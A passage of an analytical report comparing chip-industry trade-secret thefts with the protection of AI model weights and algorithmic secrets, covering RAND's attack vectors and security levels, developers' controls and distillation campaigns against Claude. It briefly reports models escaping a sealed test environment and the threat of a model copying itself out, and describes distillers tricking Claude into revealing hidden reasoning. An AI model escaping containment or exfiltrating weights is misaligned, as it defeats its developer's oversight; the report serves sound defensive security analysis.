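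South Korean companies also put stickers over visitors' cameras at important plants, and sometimes wipe visitors' devices before they leave. Asia Economy's *Warning Triggered by Camera Shutter Detection... Companies Struggle Against Outlandish Leakage Methods* reports that sensors for detecting hidden cameras have become common since early 2025. The sensors pick up the click of a shutter and alert security staff. The article gives no figures on how many cameras they detect.

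These measures make it hard to photograph machines or screens inside a fab, but they do not help elsewhere. Chen Li-ming photographed TSMC's 2-nanometre files in an external meeting room and at an engineer's home. A camera ban also does nothing against a pen, which is how a Samsung researcher allegedly copied a 600-step recipe. (Asia Economy says that he filled 12 notebooks, not 12 pages.)

### Printers and USB drives

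SK Hynix bans USB drives and records what employees print, who printed it and where they use it, according to Bizhankook's *Lured by a Sweet Job Offer…*. Wccftech reports that in 2022 an employee at the company's Shanghai office, who was about to leave for Huawei, printed files because she could not get them out on a USB drive. A court found that she had printed about 4,000 pages in four days at an office with "relatively lax security measures", as quoted by Wccftech.

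Bizhankook tells the story in dramatised form, so some details may be unreliable. It says the Shanghai office, unlike headquarters, had no security checkpoint, and that she carried the pages out in a shopping bag. Security staff questioned her in mid-July, a few weeks after the printing. She said she had shredded everything, but they found no shreds, and three days later she flew to China. Police arrested her in April 2024 when she returned to South Korea for a holiday, and she eventually received five years in prison.

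SK Hynix told The Korea Times (2024) that it went to investigators as soon as it realised she had printed the material. Its print records therefore revealed the theft much faster than Google's logs revealed Ding's, but the paper had already left the building. Both companies questioned their suspects, who then had time to act. She got away, at least for 21 months, while Ding did not.

SamMobile reports that one of Samsung's laboratories uses printer paper containing metal foil as part of a detection system. Such a system might have caught the shopping bag in Shanghai if someone had also been checking the office exit, but it would not catch notes on ordinary paper.

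Print records can also expose someone who carries nothing out. TIPO, Taiwan's patent office, describes a DRAM engineer who took screenshots of his employer's training slides on a 20-nanometre process, printed them and memorised them. In January 2017 he flew to China for a job interview. His employer discovered the copying when it checked its print records, which would not have exposed him if he had memorised the slides from his screen.

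### Limits on access

TSMC reportedly classifies its secrets by sensitivity and shares them only with employees of a suitable rank who need them for their work. ASML and NXP have put digital "walls" between departments to limit the data each employee sees, according to the Dutch newspaper NRC, reposted in translation on SemiWiki. Unlike a camera ban, restricting access limits what a thief can take by any method, including memory.

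The Russian engineer who worked at both ASML and NXP had 105 ASML documents on his computers and phones. They included confidential presentations but no blueprints for building a machine. Tom's Hardware's *Russian spy infiltrates ASML and NXP to steal technical data* says he lacked access to complete designs. This is fairly good evidence that access limits reduced the loss, though a low-ranking operator might not have known which designs to look for.

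The limits on access were not very tight. Many of the files he took had nothing to do with his duties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*. ASML and NXP have strengthened their internal security in recent years, so some of their protections may be newer than the theft. He also had 88 documents from TSMC, where he had never worked. Nobody has explained publicly how he got them, but NXP is a customer of TSMC and ASML is a supplier, so either could have held copies.

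A chipmaker could also, in principle, divide a recipe so that each team saw only its own steps. But someone would still have to understand how the steps fit together, because a change to one often requires changes to others. If prosecutors are right about the handwritten copy, at least one Samsung researcher could read all 600 steps.

Access limits can also fail when employees share passwords, as happened at TSMC when Chen Wei-chieh borrowed a colleague's. They are also hard to enforce against senior people. In March 2024 TSMC moved Lo Wei-jen to an advisory unit with no authority over research. TSMC says he still called meetings with research departments and asked them for information about future processes. The Taiwanese law lecturer 章忠信 (2026), in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, thinks the departments could hardly have refused him. He argues that companies find secrecy rules hardest to apply to senior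 executives, whose leaks do the most damage.

### Logs and alarms

章忠信 also summarises press reports about TSMC's monitoring system, which TSMC has not confirmed. According to these reports, the system records who opened which information, when, from where, on what device and for how long, and what they did with it. It alerts security staff to unusual behaviour, such as a burst of downloads, or a login from outside the building on the account of someone who is inside.

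Newspapers reported that this system uncovered the leak to Tokyo Electron's salesman by detecting that an engineer was turning pages at an unnaturally regular pace. They also reported that security footage from a Starbucks near TSMC showed the salesman photographing the screen. The court's summary places the photography elsewhere, so the Starbucks story may be wrong or may concern another meeting. According to TrendForce's *The TSMC 2nm Leak Lesson* (2025), TSMC began investigating in late June 2025 and found that the salesman had taken nearly a thousand photographs. Other reports put the number in the hundreds.

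ASML's logs show that on 16 and 17 December 2020 the Russian engineer downloaded documents he did not need for his work, but the downloads triggered no alarm. Investigators noticed the log entries about four years later. Setting an alarm's threshold is difficult because a sensitive alarm will also react to many engineers who are just busy or curious, and security staff may start to ignore it.

Encryption mainly protects against people without an account. A TSMC lawyer told teiss that hackers who stole the company's register of trade secrets could not read it because the archived files are encrypted. That should be true of someone who copies the database, but probably not of a hacker who logs in as an employee entitled to read it. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Leak Case* (2025) explains that the register also gives TSMC a dated record of its secrets and, together with the monitoring, helps the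 company assemble evidence quickly for a lawsuit.

### Working from home

When employees work from home, no guard can see them photograph their screens. After the pandemic began, Samsung extended its remote-access system to all employees working from home. The system blocks screen captures. Kim reports in *Samsung Electronics Caught Attempting to 'Leak' Core Semiconductor Technology* that an employee in the foundry division got around this by photographing files on a monitor. Samsung became suspicious because its records showed that he had opened hundreds of files in one day. It was not clear whether the photographs had reached anyone else.

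TSMC records remote sessions on video. *115年度刑營聲字第5號* (2026), an order from Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院), concerns a former employee accused of photographing his screen. The recording shows him viewing page 24 of a presentation at 7.46 pm on 10 December 2024. TSMC says the page matches one of the images in evidence. It filed a complaint five months later.

The secrets in that case concerned a 0.13-micrometre process for power chips, an old technology that TSMC still considers worth protecting. The court let the defendant and his lawyer read the evidence only on its premises and barred them from taking notes or photographs.

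Neither company's system stopped the photography, but photographing a screen page by page limits how much a thief can take. Opening so many pages also leaves a record, though a thief who took only ten pages a week might never stand out.

### Visitors and departing employees

TSMC's suppliers must sign a confidentiality letter and complete a training course before they enter its premises, and new employees take a course on their first day. In 2017 TSMC also made 24 posters and eight short films about protecting secrets. Afterwards, 93 per cent of employees agreed that the campaign had deepened their awareness, but this doesn't show that it reduced theft. The engineers who helped Chen Li-ming presumably did so despite having taken the first-day course.

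Visitor rules are less effective against people with a legitimate reason to be in a fab, such as an equipment supplier's staff. Park's *Confidential Information Theft on the Rise* describes a South Korean supplier that was caught in 2010 after stealing a chipmaker's documents under the pretext of after-sales service.

Departing employees often sign a reminder of their obligations. TSMC's general counsel interviewed Lo on 22 July 2025, gave him a letter about his non-compete agreement and asked where he was going. Lo said he would join an academic institution, much as Liang had said 16 years earlier. Lo joined Intel in October. Taiwanese media reported that he had left TSMC with dozens of boxes of notes.

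South Korean chipmakers ask departing staff to promise not to join a competitor. Asia Economy calls this largely a formality that gives the company a basis for legal action later. An exit interview can still prompt the company to check what an employee recently downloaded and printed, and that check is more likely to reveal a theft than anything the employee says.

### How the thefts came to light

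The table covers the thefts and suspected thefts from earlier sections that have a reasonably clear account of how they were discovered. "First known" means the earliest copying, access or disclosure identified or alleged.

| Case | How it came to light | First known | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Ding) | Google noticed an upload, then learned of his start-up and searched its logs | May 2022 | December 2023 | 19 months |
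| TSMC (Chen Li-ming) | TSMC noticed irregularities | August 2023 | By July 2025 | Up to 23 months |
| TSMC (Chen Wei-chieh) | Chen Li-ming's confession and files in the supplier's cloud storage | May 2024 | Between July 2025 and January 2026 | 14 to 20 months |
| SK Hynix (image sensors) | Internal audit | February 2022 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Intel (engineer laid off) | Security software blocked his first attempt | During his last weeks | At the first attempt | None, but he succeeded days later |
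| ASML and NXP (Russian engineer) | Report by the Dutch intelligence service | December 2020 | By August 2024 | Up to 44 months |
| TSMC (Liang) | He openly joined Samsung | 2009, according to TSMC | July 2011 | About 2 years |
| BelGaN | Investigation of the company's bankruptcy | Unknown | After the 2024 bankruptcy | Unknown |
| First Taiwanese company (Chimera) | Monitoring by CyCraft | December 2019 | December 2019 | Days |
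| Second Taiwanese company (Chimera) | A business partner noticed odd traffic, or the victim found it during a network upgrade | 2018 | 2019 | More than a year |
| NXP (Chimera) | Investigation of an attack on an airline | October 2017 | January 2020 | 27 months |

Only two of the victims reacted within days, and one of them still lost the files. In the other seven cases with a known delay, the victims took more than a year to react. Some of these companies had the evidence in their own records for most of that time, so they needed better ways to notice it more than they needed extra data.

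Luck played a large part in finding the thefts, most clearly at NXP and BelGaN. None of the cases in the table is known to have started with a tip from a colleague, although the former intern who scanned Ding's badge could have given one. Tokyo Electron's subsidiary reported evidence, but only after TSMC complained. UMC's IT department found Micron's files, but a senior vice president bypassed the department.

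Some thefts are hard to place in a single category. In July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also named Chen, for allegedly copying 21 documents in 2023 and 2024 for a planned company in China. According to *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026), TSMC discovered the copying in an internal investigation and recovered all the documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors traced the case to an investigation of an alleged espionage network linked to China's military. Both accounts may be right, since a question from investigators could have led TSMC to check its logs.

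### The thefts missing from the record

A theft becomes publicly known only if someone discovers it and someone discloses it. Clumsy insiders are therefore overrepresented among known cases, because an employee who prints 4,000 pages just before leaving is easier to notice than a hacker using a valid password.

Invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that 60 per cent of insider thefts and 10 per cent of intrusions are found and made public. A record of 30 insider cases and five intrusions would then imply 50 of each (30 ÷ 0.6 and 5 ÷ 0.1), despite containing six times as many insider cases. If only 5 per cent of intrusions became known, the same record would imply 100 intrusions, twice the number of insider thefts. If 25 per cent did, it would imply 20. Nobody knows the real percentages, so the chip cases cannot show whether insiders or hackers steal more.

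The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason. A theft that began in 2018 and is still undiscovered is not in the table. If a company has deleted its old logs, the copying may also have begun earlier than the first known instance.

Companies keep quiet about some of the thefts they discover. Another TSMC engineer, named Liao, had also let Tokyo Electron's salesman photograph secrets. Liao had not intended the secrets for use abroad, so prosecutors could pursue him only if TSMC complained. TSMC did not, and they dropped the case. 章忠信 assumes that Liao had cooperated. If the law had also required a complaint to prosecute the other engineers, and TSMC had not made one, there might have been no public case.

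Hackers sometimes publicise a theft themselves. In November 2026 TSMC disclosed that criminals had taken employees' personal data from one of its cloud providers. Four days earlier, according to *TSMC confirms employee data breach tied to cloud service provider* (Greig, 2026), a hacker had offered 6.9 gigabytes of such data on a criminal forum for about $200,000. The theft did not involve chip technology, and someone who steals a process recipe for a rival has no reason to advertise it.

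### Prevention and evidence

The controls shown to have prevented something were those that made an action impossible. SK Hynix's USB ban stopped an employee from copying files to a drive, and Samsung's remote-access system stopped another from taking screenshots. Both employees switched to slower methods that left more traces. Access limits may have prevented more, because an employee who cannot open a file cannot copy it onto paper either.

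Access logs, print records, recordings of remote sessions, exit letters and TSMC's register mostly provided evidence after a theft. This evidence helped to convict people and sometimes to recover documents. Monitoring can also limit a theft in progress if someone reads the alerts and acts on them, as CyCraft did at the first Taiwanese company. At Google and ASML, nobody reacted to the early copying, and the logs were useful only to investigators.

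This comparison probably understates how well the preventive controls work. If an engineer gives up on a theft because he cannot take his phone into the fab, there is no court case to show that the ban worked. Chipmakers may know how often their systems block an attempt that the employee does not repeat, but they do not appear to publish the numbers.

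## Protecting model weights

Theft of a model's weights is easier to make impossible, or at least very slow, than theft of a chip recipe. An engineer has to read a recipe to use it, and can then memorize, photograph or copy it by hand. Someone can use a model without seeing its weights, which are too numerous to copy by hand. If one photograph of a screen captured 3 kilobytes of text, a terabyte would take more than 300 million photographs. By comparison, Chen Li-ming reportedly took nearly a thousand of TSMC's files.

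Model weights are hard to protect because a developer needs many copies of them. During training, thousands of chips each hold a piece of the model in memory, and the software regularly saves the whole model as a checkpoint so that a crash does not ruin weeks of work. A checkpoint from late in training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Researchers then copy the model to modify or study it. Employees use it inside the company, and customers use it through servers that hold many more copies, often in a cloud provider's data centres. Sometimes another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

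Serving a model to the public probably requires the most copies of its weights, but very few people need direct access to them. Research uses fewer copies, but more people want direct access because studying how a model works may require reading the weights themselves.

### The main controls

The most basic control is to keep weights on servers and off employees' devices. Ding copied Google's documents on his work laptop and uploaded them from there. Weights that never reach a laptop cannot be stolen that way. This rule also makes it easier for the developer to know where its copies are, which it must know before it can guard them. An attacker who found one forgotten checkpoint on a badly protected server could steal the weights even if every other copy were secure.

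Limiting how many people have access to the weights reduces the number of possible thieves and of passwords worth stealing. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had given broad access to many of the documents he copied. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A hardened interface makes this disagreement less important. It is a small program between the users and the weights file that accepts only a few simple requests, such as running the model on a piece of text, and returns only the result. An engineer can then test the model without being able to copy it. ASML's digital walls hid documents from people who did not need them, but anyone with access could still take them. Researchers often want more than simple requests, however, and each additional type of request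 gives an attacker something else to exploit.

Developers can also require a second person to approve sensitive actions, such as copying the weights or changing who has access. This would have made theft harder for Chen Wei-chieh, the TSMC engineer who borrowed one colleague's password. But the safeguard only works if the second person is willing to refuse. A colleague scanned Ding's badge as a favour, and TSMC's research departments apparently did not refuse Lo Wei-jen's requests for information. Approval is probably more effective when it comes from a security team that does not report to the person asking.

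Confidential computing protects weights while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but the computer has to decrypt the file to use it. Anyone with full control of the machine can then read it from memory. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. Before the developer releases the key, the hardware sends a signed statement of which software it is running, and the developer checks that nobody has altered that software.

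Confidential computing is mainly useful against outsiders who host the model. SK Hynix could not control what its supplier did with its transistor technology, but a developer could, in principle, use confidential computing to let a cloud company run a model that the company's staff cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for large-scale use. Nvidia's newer AI chips support it. In October 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the server extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions using equipment that cost under $1,000, so the servers still need guards and locked doors.

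An insider programme looks for employees who may misuse their access. It includes monitoring, training, and a way for staff to report concerns about a colleague. For its fourth level of protection, RAND also recommends occasionally testing employees' integrity. Such a programme might have found that Ding was running a company in Shanghai, or prompted the colleague who had his badge to tell someone. The programme also needs people to read the logs, as ASML's case showed.

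### The arithmetic of egress limits

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. The time a theft would take is the file's size in bits (eight per byte) divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
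|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same weights reduced to four bits each | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| 14,000 pages of plain text, as in Ding's case | 42 megabytes | 3 seconds | Under 6 minutes |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | Half a second | 48 seconds |

The lower limit delays theft of the model by about three months and theft of 2,000 pages of documents by less than a minute. If a theft is interrupted, half of a chipmaker's documents may still be very useful, but half of a model's weights would probably not work.

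The limit has to leave room for the model's answers, but text needs very little. If one copy of a model produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users together, at about four bytes a token, it sends 0.32 megabits a second, well under the lower limit. But a developer might run 1,000 such copies, and a thief who controlled all of them could send out 320 megabits a second and take the terabyte in about seven hours. The developer therefore has to watch the total as well as each machine. Images, video and researchers' transfers of large files between sites need far more capacity than text.

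RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have had different environments in mind, since a limit seems much less disruptive on a server that only handles customers' queries than on a research cluster.

The calculation assumes that the weights can leave only over the network. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and a fast one can copy the file in about 17 minutes. A cloud provider or customer may also hold a copy behind a weaker limit. A hacker with an administrator's password could raise the limit, so RAND wants hardware to enforce it at the fourth level.

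A limit on outbound data speed also requires someone to notice the theft while it is going on. Hackers were in NXP's network for 27 months, long enough to take almost nine one-terabyte models at 1 megabit a second. Lapsus$, which claimed to have taken about a terabyte from Nvidia, was probably far less patient, and a limit would work better against a group like that.

### RAND's 38 attack vectors

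RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. It found real examples of most of the vectors. The table shows the closest chip case for each category, where there is one, although the matches are rough.

| Category | Vectors | Example | Closest chip case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the victim has not fixed | Phishing in Taiwan's chip industry |
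| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking someone into giving up a password | NXP; Chen Wei-chieh |
| Breaking the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software | Possibly NXP, where hackers got past two-step verification |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy | TSMC's files in a supplier's cloud storage |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training another model on the model's answers | None |
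| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's electromagnetic signals | None known |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre | None known |
| Supply chain | 3 | Stealing from a vendor that has the information | Tokyo Electron; SK Hynix's supplier |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | XTAL, which recruited ASML's staff while they still worked there |

Experts estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. Eight of the methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Others require little money. For example, anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that gives its owner remote control of the computer it is plugged into.

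A strong defense against one method of theft does not make up for a weak defense against another. Excellent network security is of little use if a bribed technician can walk out with a drive.

### The five weight security levels

RAND used the scores and further advice from its experts to decide which measures belong at each level of protection. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

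| Level | Meant to stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Most amateurs | Access control, logs, a second login step, basic encryption |
| WSL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| WSL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Hardened interfaces, approval by several people, an insider programme, two independent layers of defence |
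| WSL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Isolated storage, output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| WSL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network for weights not in public use, severe limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

An attacker has to defeat each independent layer of defence separately, so a single unknown flaw does not give access to everything. The number of layers needed rises steeply against leading states because they may have a large stock of unknown flaws.

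WSL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so a developer at that level could follow good industry practice and still have no reliable defence against someone like Ding. WSL3 is therefore the lowest level that covers most of the thefts in the chip cases. At WSL4 the work becomes much less convenient, and RAND recommends that the security team be able to overrule other departments. UMC's security staff lacked that power when they found Micron's files.

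The experts agreed on the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. A few thought WSL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, the upper levels are better seen as informed guesses than as tested standards. RAND said in 2024 that WSL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

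### What developers have in place

Most public information about developers' security comes from the developers themselves, who describe it in general terms. No outside organisation appears to have published a full audit that gives a frontier developer a WSL grade.

Anthropic has published the most detail. In May 2025 it said it had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outbound traffic. It expected to lower the traffic limits until it would be very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic aimed the controls mainly at capable attackers without state backing. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard it was trying to meet, so it was not claiming to meet all of WSL3.

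In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security, because it thought Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that fewer people and automated programs now have permanent access to systems that contain weights, though it does not say how many accounts kept that access. Computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, which is stricter than slowing it down, although a developer still has to make exceptions. About 150 product engineers also moved temporarily to work on security, reliability and privacy.

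Anthropic also named the threat that its own models might hack their way out of its systems, which chipmakers have not had to consider. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Like an insider, a model that tried to copy itself would already be operating close to the weights, so egress limits and isolation would also be useful against it.

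On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had taken further steps to slow its own development, including delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of that model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended), according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

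The delay is better evidence than most security announcements because Anthropic gave something up by waiting. It also means Anthropic did not consider its security in November good enough for its next model. Outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell, or how much of the six weeks went to security.

OpenAI said in 2024 that several people had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights, and that its research network allowed connections only to specified internet addresses. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security, keeping some technology on offline computers and using fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms.

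Google DeepMind has tied its safety policy to RAND's levels. Its February 2025 framework recommended WSL2 for models that could significantly help with serious cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction. It recommended WSL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and WSL4 for models that could automate it. These were recommendations for the whole field, and the framework did not say which level Google had reached.

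In August 2025 xAI wrote that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. That same month it sued Xuechen Li for allegedly stealing its code. The allegation is unproven and does not concern weights, but it is a reason to be careful with such assurances.

Outside estimates of developers' security are rough. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which a fictional leading developer was at WSL2 and working towards WSL3. The scenario is now more than a year and a half old, and Anthropic, at least, has done a good deal to improve its security since. The measures that Anthropic and OpenAI describe include several from WSL3, so a reasonable guess is that the leading developers are between WSL2 and WSL3, with parts of higher levels in place. Nothing public suggests that any of them has reached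 WSL4.

Since 2025, a group called the SL5 Task Force has been working out what WSL5 would require, so that developers could adopt it within a few years if they decided they needed to. The hardest part is probably protecting the weights while serving the model to customers. A developer can disconnect stored checkpoints from every outside network, but a server that customers use has to stay connected. RAND suggested developing a device that would hold the weights and allow only the operations needed to run the model.

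### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are more useful if they include the model's reasoning, because the rival's model can then learn how to work through a problem. A rival can also use the stronger model to grade the work of the model it is training.

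Distillation does not produce the original model's weights, and the copy is usually worse. In a related method, model extraction, attackers try to calculate the weights themselves from the model's answers. In 2024 researchers recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, but nobody is publicly known to have extracted a whole frontier model this way. RAND includes both methods in its list of 38 ways to steal model weights.

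Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is often legitimate. The controversy is about using it to copy a competitor's model without permission. TechInformed reports that on 12 February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek, in a memo to a US House committee, of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages and answers with its Claude models.

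In June Anthropic reported larger numbers, telling two US senators that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware. A September threat report by Anthropic (2026) gave much higher totals.

| Developer | February accusation | September accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
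| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The September total for Alibaba is about five times the June figure, although the periods overlap. The campaign may have grown over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

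Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers generally went through proxy services, which resell access and keep creating new accounts. Limits on individual accounts do little to stop this. The June figures imply an average of only about 1,150 exchanges per account, which an ordinary software company could reach. Anthropic instead looked for patterns, such as thousands of similar requests aimed at the same ability. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

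Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning and hides the full version. It also returns a coded reference to the full reasoning so that it can continue the conversation later. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Both companies also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and the customers thought the answers came from Moonshot's own model, Kimi.

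Anthropic has an interest in these accusations, since it competes with the Chinese developers and supports export controls on chips, and only it can see the full records. Its evidence that the campaigns took place seems fairly strong, because it traced some accounts to particular researchers. Its claim that the developers' progress depended heavily on distillation is harder to check. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in February seem too few to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, though 12 million in two weeks might matter a great deal. As with CXMT, outsiders cannot separate what the recipient took from what its own engineers achieved.

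Controls on weights do almost nothing against distillation. If an exchange contains 10 kilobytes of text on average, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to about 1.5 terabytes, as much data as a large model's weights. Egress limits let all of it through because the service has to send answers to its users.

The chip industry's closest parallel to distilling a rival's model is reverse engineering, in which a company buys a competitor's chip, removes it layer by layer and studies the circuits. A 1984 US law that protects chip layouts explicitly allows this, and lets the company use what it learns in its own original layout. Congress wanted to stop straightforward copying without preventing engineers from learning from each other's products. A developer that distils a rival's model can argue that it is also just studying a product on the market.

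The parallel is weaker in two respects. First, someone who buys a chip owns it, while an AI developer's customers agree to terms that usually forbid using the model's answers to train a competing model. The accused developers also allegedly used false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be wrongful whether or not distillation itself is. Second, someone who copies a chip still has to work out how to manufacture it, whereas a model's answers can be used directly for training.

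Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. AI developers are in an awkward position to answer, because they trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' lawsuit over pirated books.

Developers have made distillation harder. Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it now stops new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The company calls this early evidence, and distillers have adapted before. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) is pessimistic about stopping them, but he wrote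 it three months before Anthropic reported these results.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Protecting weights against states is expensive, and sceptics doubt that the weights are worth the expense. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that models with openly published weights were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A state that steals a model may therefore get little more than it could download for free within a year. The security measures would also slow down the developer's own researchers, possibly doing the developer more harm than the theft would.

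If the estimate that open models catch up in three months is right, even a modest defence could be enough against some thieves. At a transfer rate of 1 megabit a second, a one-terabyte model would also take about three months to steal. The thief could still use the model, but would have little lead over open models by then.

This argument applies more to a commercial rival than to an intelligence service. A rival wants to stay ahead for years, but a service may need only a few weeks to break into foreign networks. Someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights while Anthropic was restricting the model could have used them to attack unpatched software without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring.

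The estimates also compare only publicly available models. Developers have stronger models that they have not released, so a thief inside the network could gain a longer lead than the public gap suggests. Stolen weights go out of date, but an intruder who kept access to an AI developer's network could take each new model as it was finished. The hackers who breached NXP came back every few weeks for new designs.

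Chinese models may also be close behind partly because of distillation. If Anthropic's new defences hold, the gap could widen, which would make stolen weights more valuable and give states a stronger reason to steal them. But the gap might hardly change, because Chinese developers also do a great deal of their own research.

Protecting weights also matters for safety, because a developer that delays a model to make it safer uses up some of its lead, and a theft could eliminate the rest at once. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project argues that making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The group concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary, which suggests that security can provide some of the time needed, but not enough.

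WSL3 seems justified for any frontier model, because criminals and insiders are a realistic threat and careful companies take many of the measures anyway. The case for WSL5 depends on how dangerous future models turn out to be and how far ahead of open models they are. Both are unknown, but some WSL5 measures take years to build. A developer that waits until it is sure it needs them will probably have to choose between delaying a model and training it without adequate protection.

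## Protecting algorithmic secrets

An AI developer could secure its weights perfectly and still lose the methods it used to produce them. Researchers have to read, discuss and remember these methods to do their jobs, so most controls that protect weights would not protect the methods. In this respect, algorithmic secrets are much more like chip recipes than like weights.

### Comparison with a chip recipe

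Algorithmic secrets resemble semiconductor trade secrets most closely in size. Some are much shorter than Samsung's 600-step recipe, and even a long one is a small amount of data. For example, a training system of 50,000 lines, at about 40 characters a line, is 2 megabytes. If a network's egress limit were low enough that a terabyte of weights took three months to copy out, the training system would take 16 seconds.

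Algorithmic secrets are spread across more places than chipmaking recipes. A recipe is useful mainly inside a fab, so most people who need it work behind a gate where guards can take their phones. AI researchers can work on a laptop at home, in a shared office or at a conference, and they take algorithmic secrets to these places.

Chipmaking and algorithmic secrets both depend partly on unwritten knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified several themes in their experts' discussions, including the importance of knowing what does not work and how easily people can share an idea in a 30-minute call. Unwritten knowledge probably protects an AI developer less than a chipmaker, though, because a rival can often fill the gaps with quick experiments on small models.

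Staff turnover is harder to compare because no published figures appear to cover both AI developers and chipmakers. The known cases suggest that companies in both industries lose people in groups. Samsung engineers went to CXMT, and in the summer of 2025 Meta hired a series of researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. AI researchers can probably move more easily, because many of them work in California, where employers cannot make them wait before joining a competitor and other AI employers may be nearby.

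Algorithmic secrets usually lose their value much sooner than recipes do, and a rival can learn some of them just by looking at the product. For example, when OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, its competitors learned that the idea worked.

### RAND's 2026 study

A study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published on 20 July 2026, is the first systematic attempt to work out what protecting algorithmic secrets would take. It relies heavily on 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025 while the other ten took part remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They asked whether each grade of attacker could use each method of theft, and converted the yes-or-no answers to a scale from 1 to 5.

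The study lists 44 methods, compared with 38 in RAND's earlier work on weights. It describes six as new.

| New method | How it works | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees | Someone who has left passes on what he remembers or kept | Liang at Samsung; CXMT's recruits |
| Elicitation | A stranger steers a friendly technical conversation towards a secret | None known |
| Internal surveillance | A hidden microphone or camera records people inside the building | Recorder found at OpenAI (alleged) |
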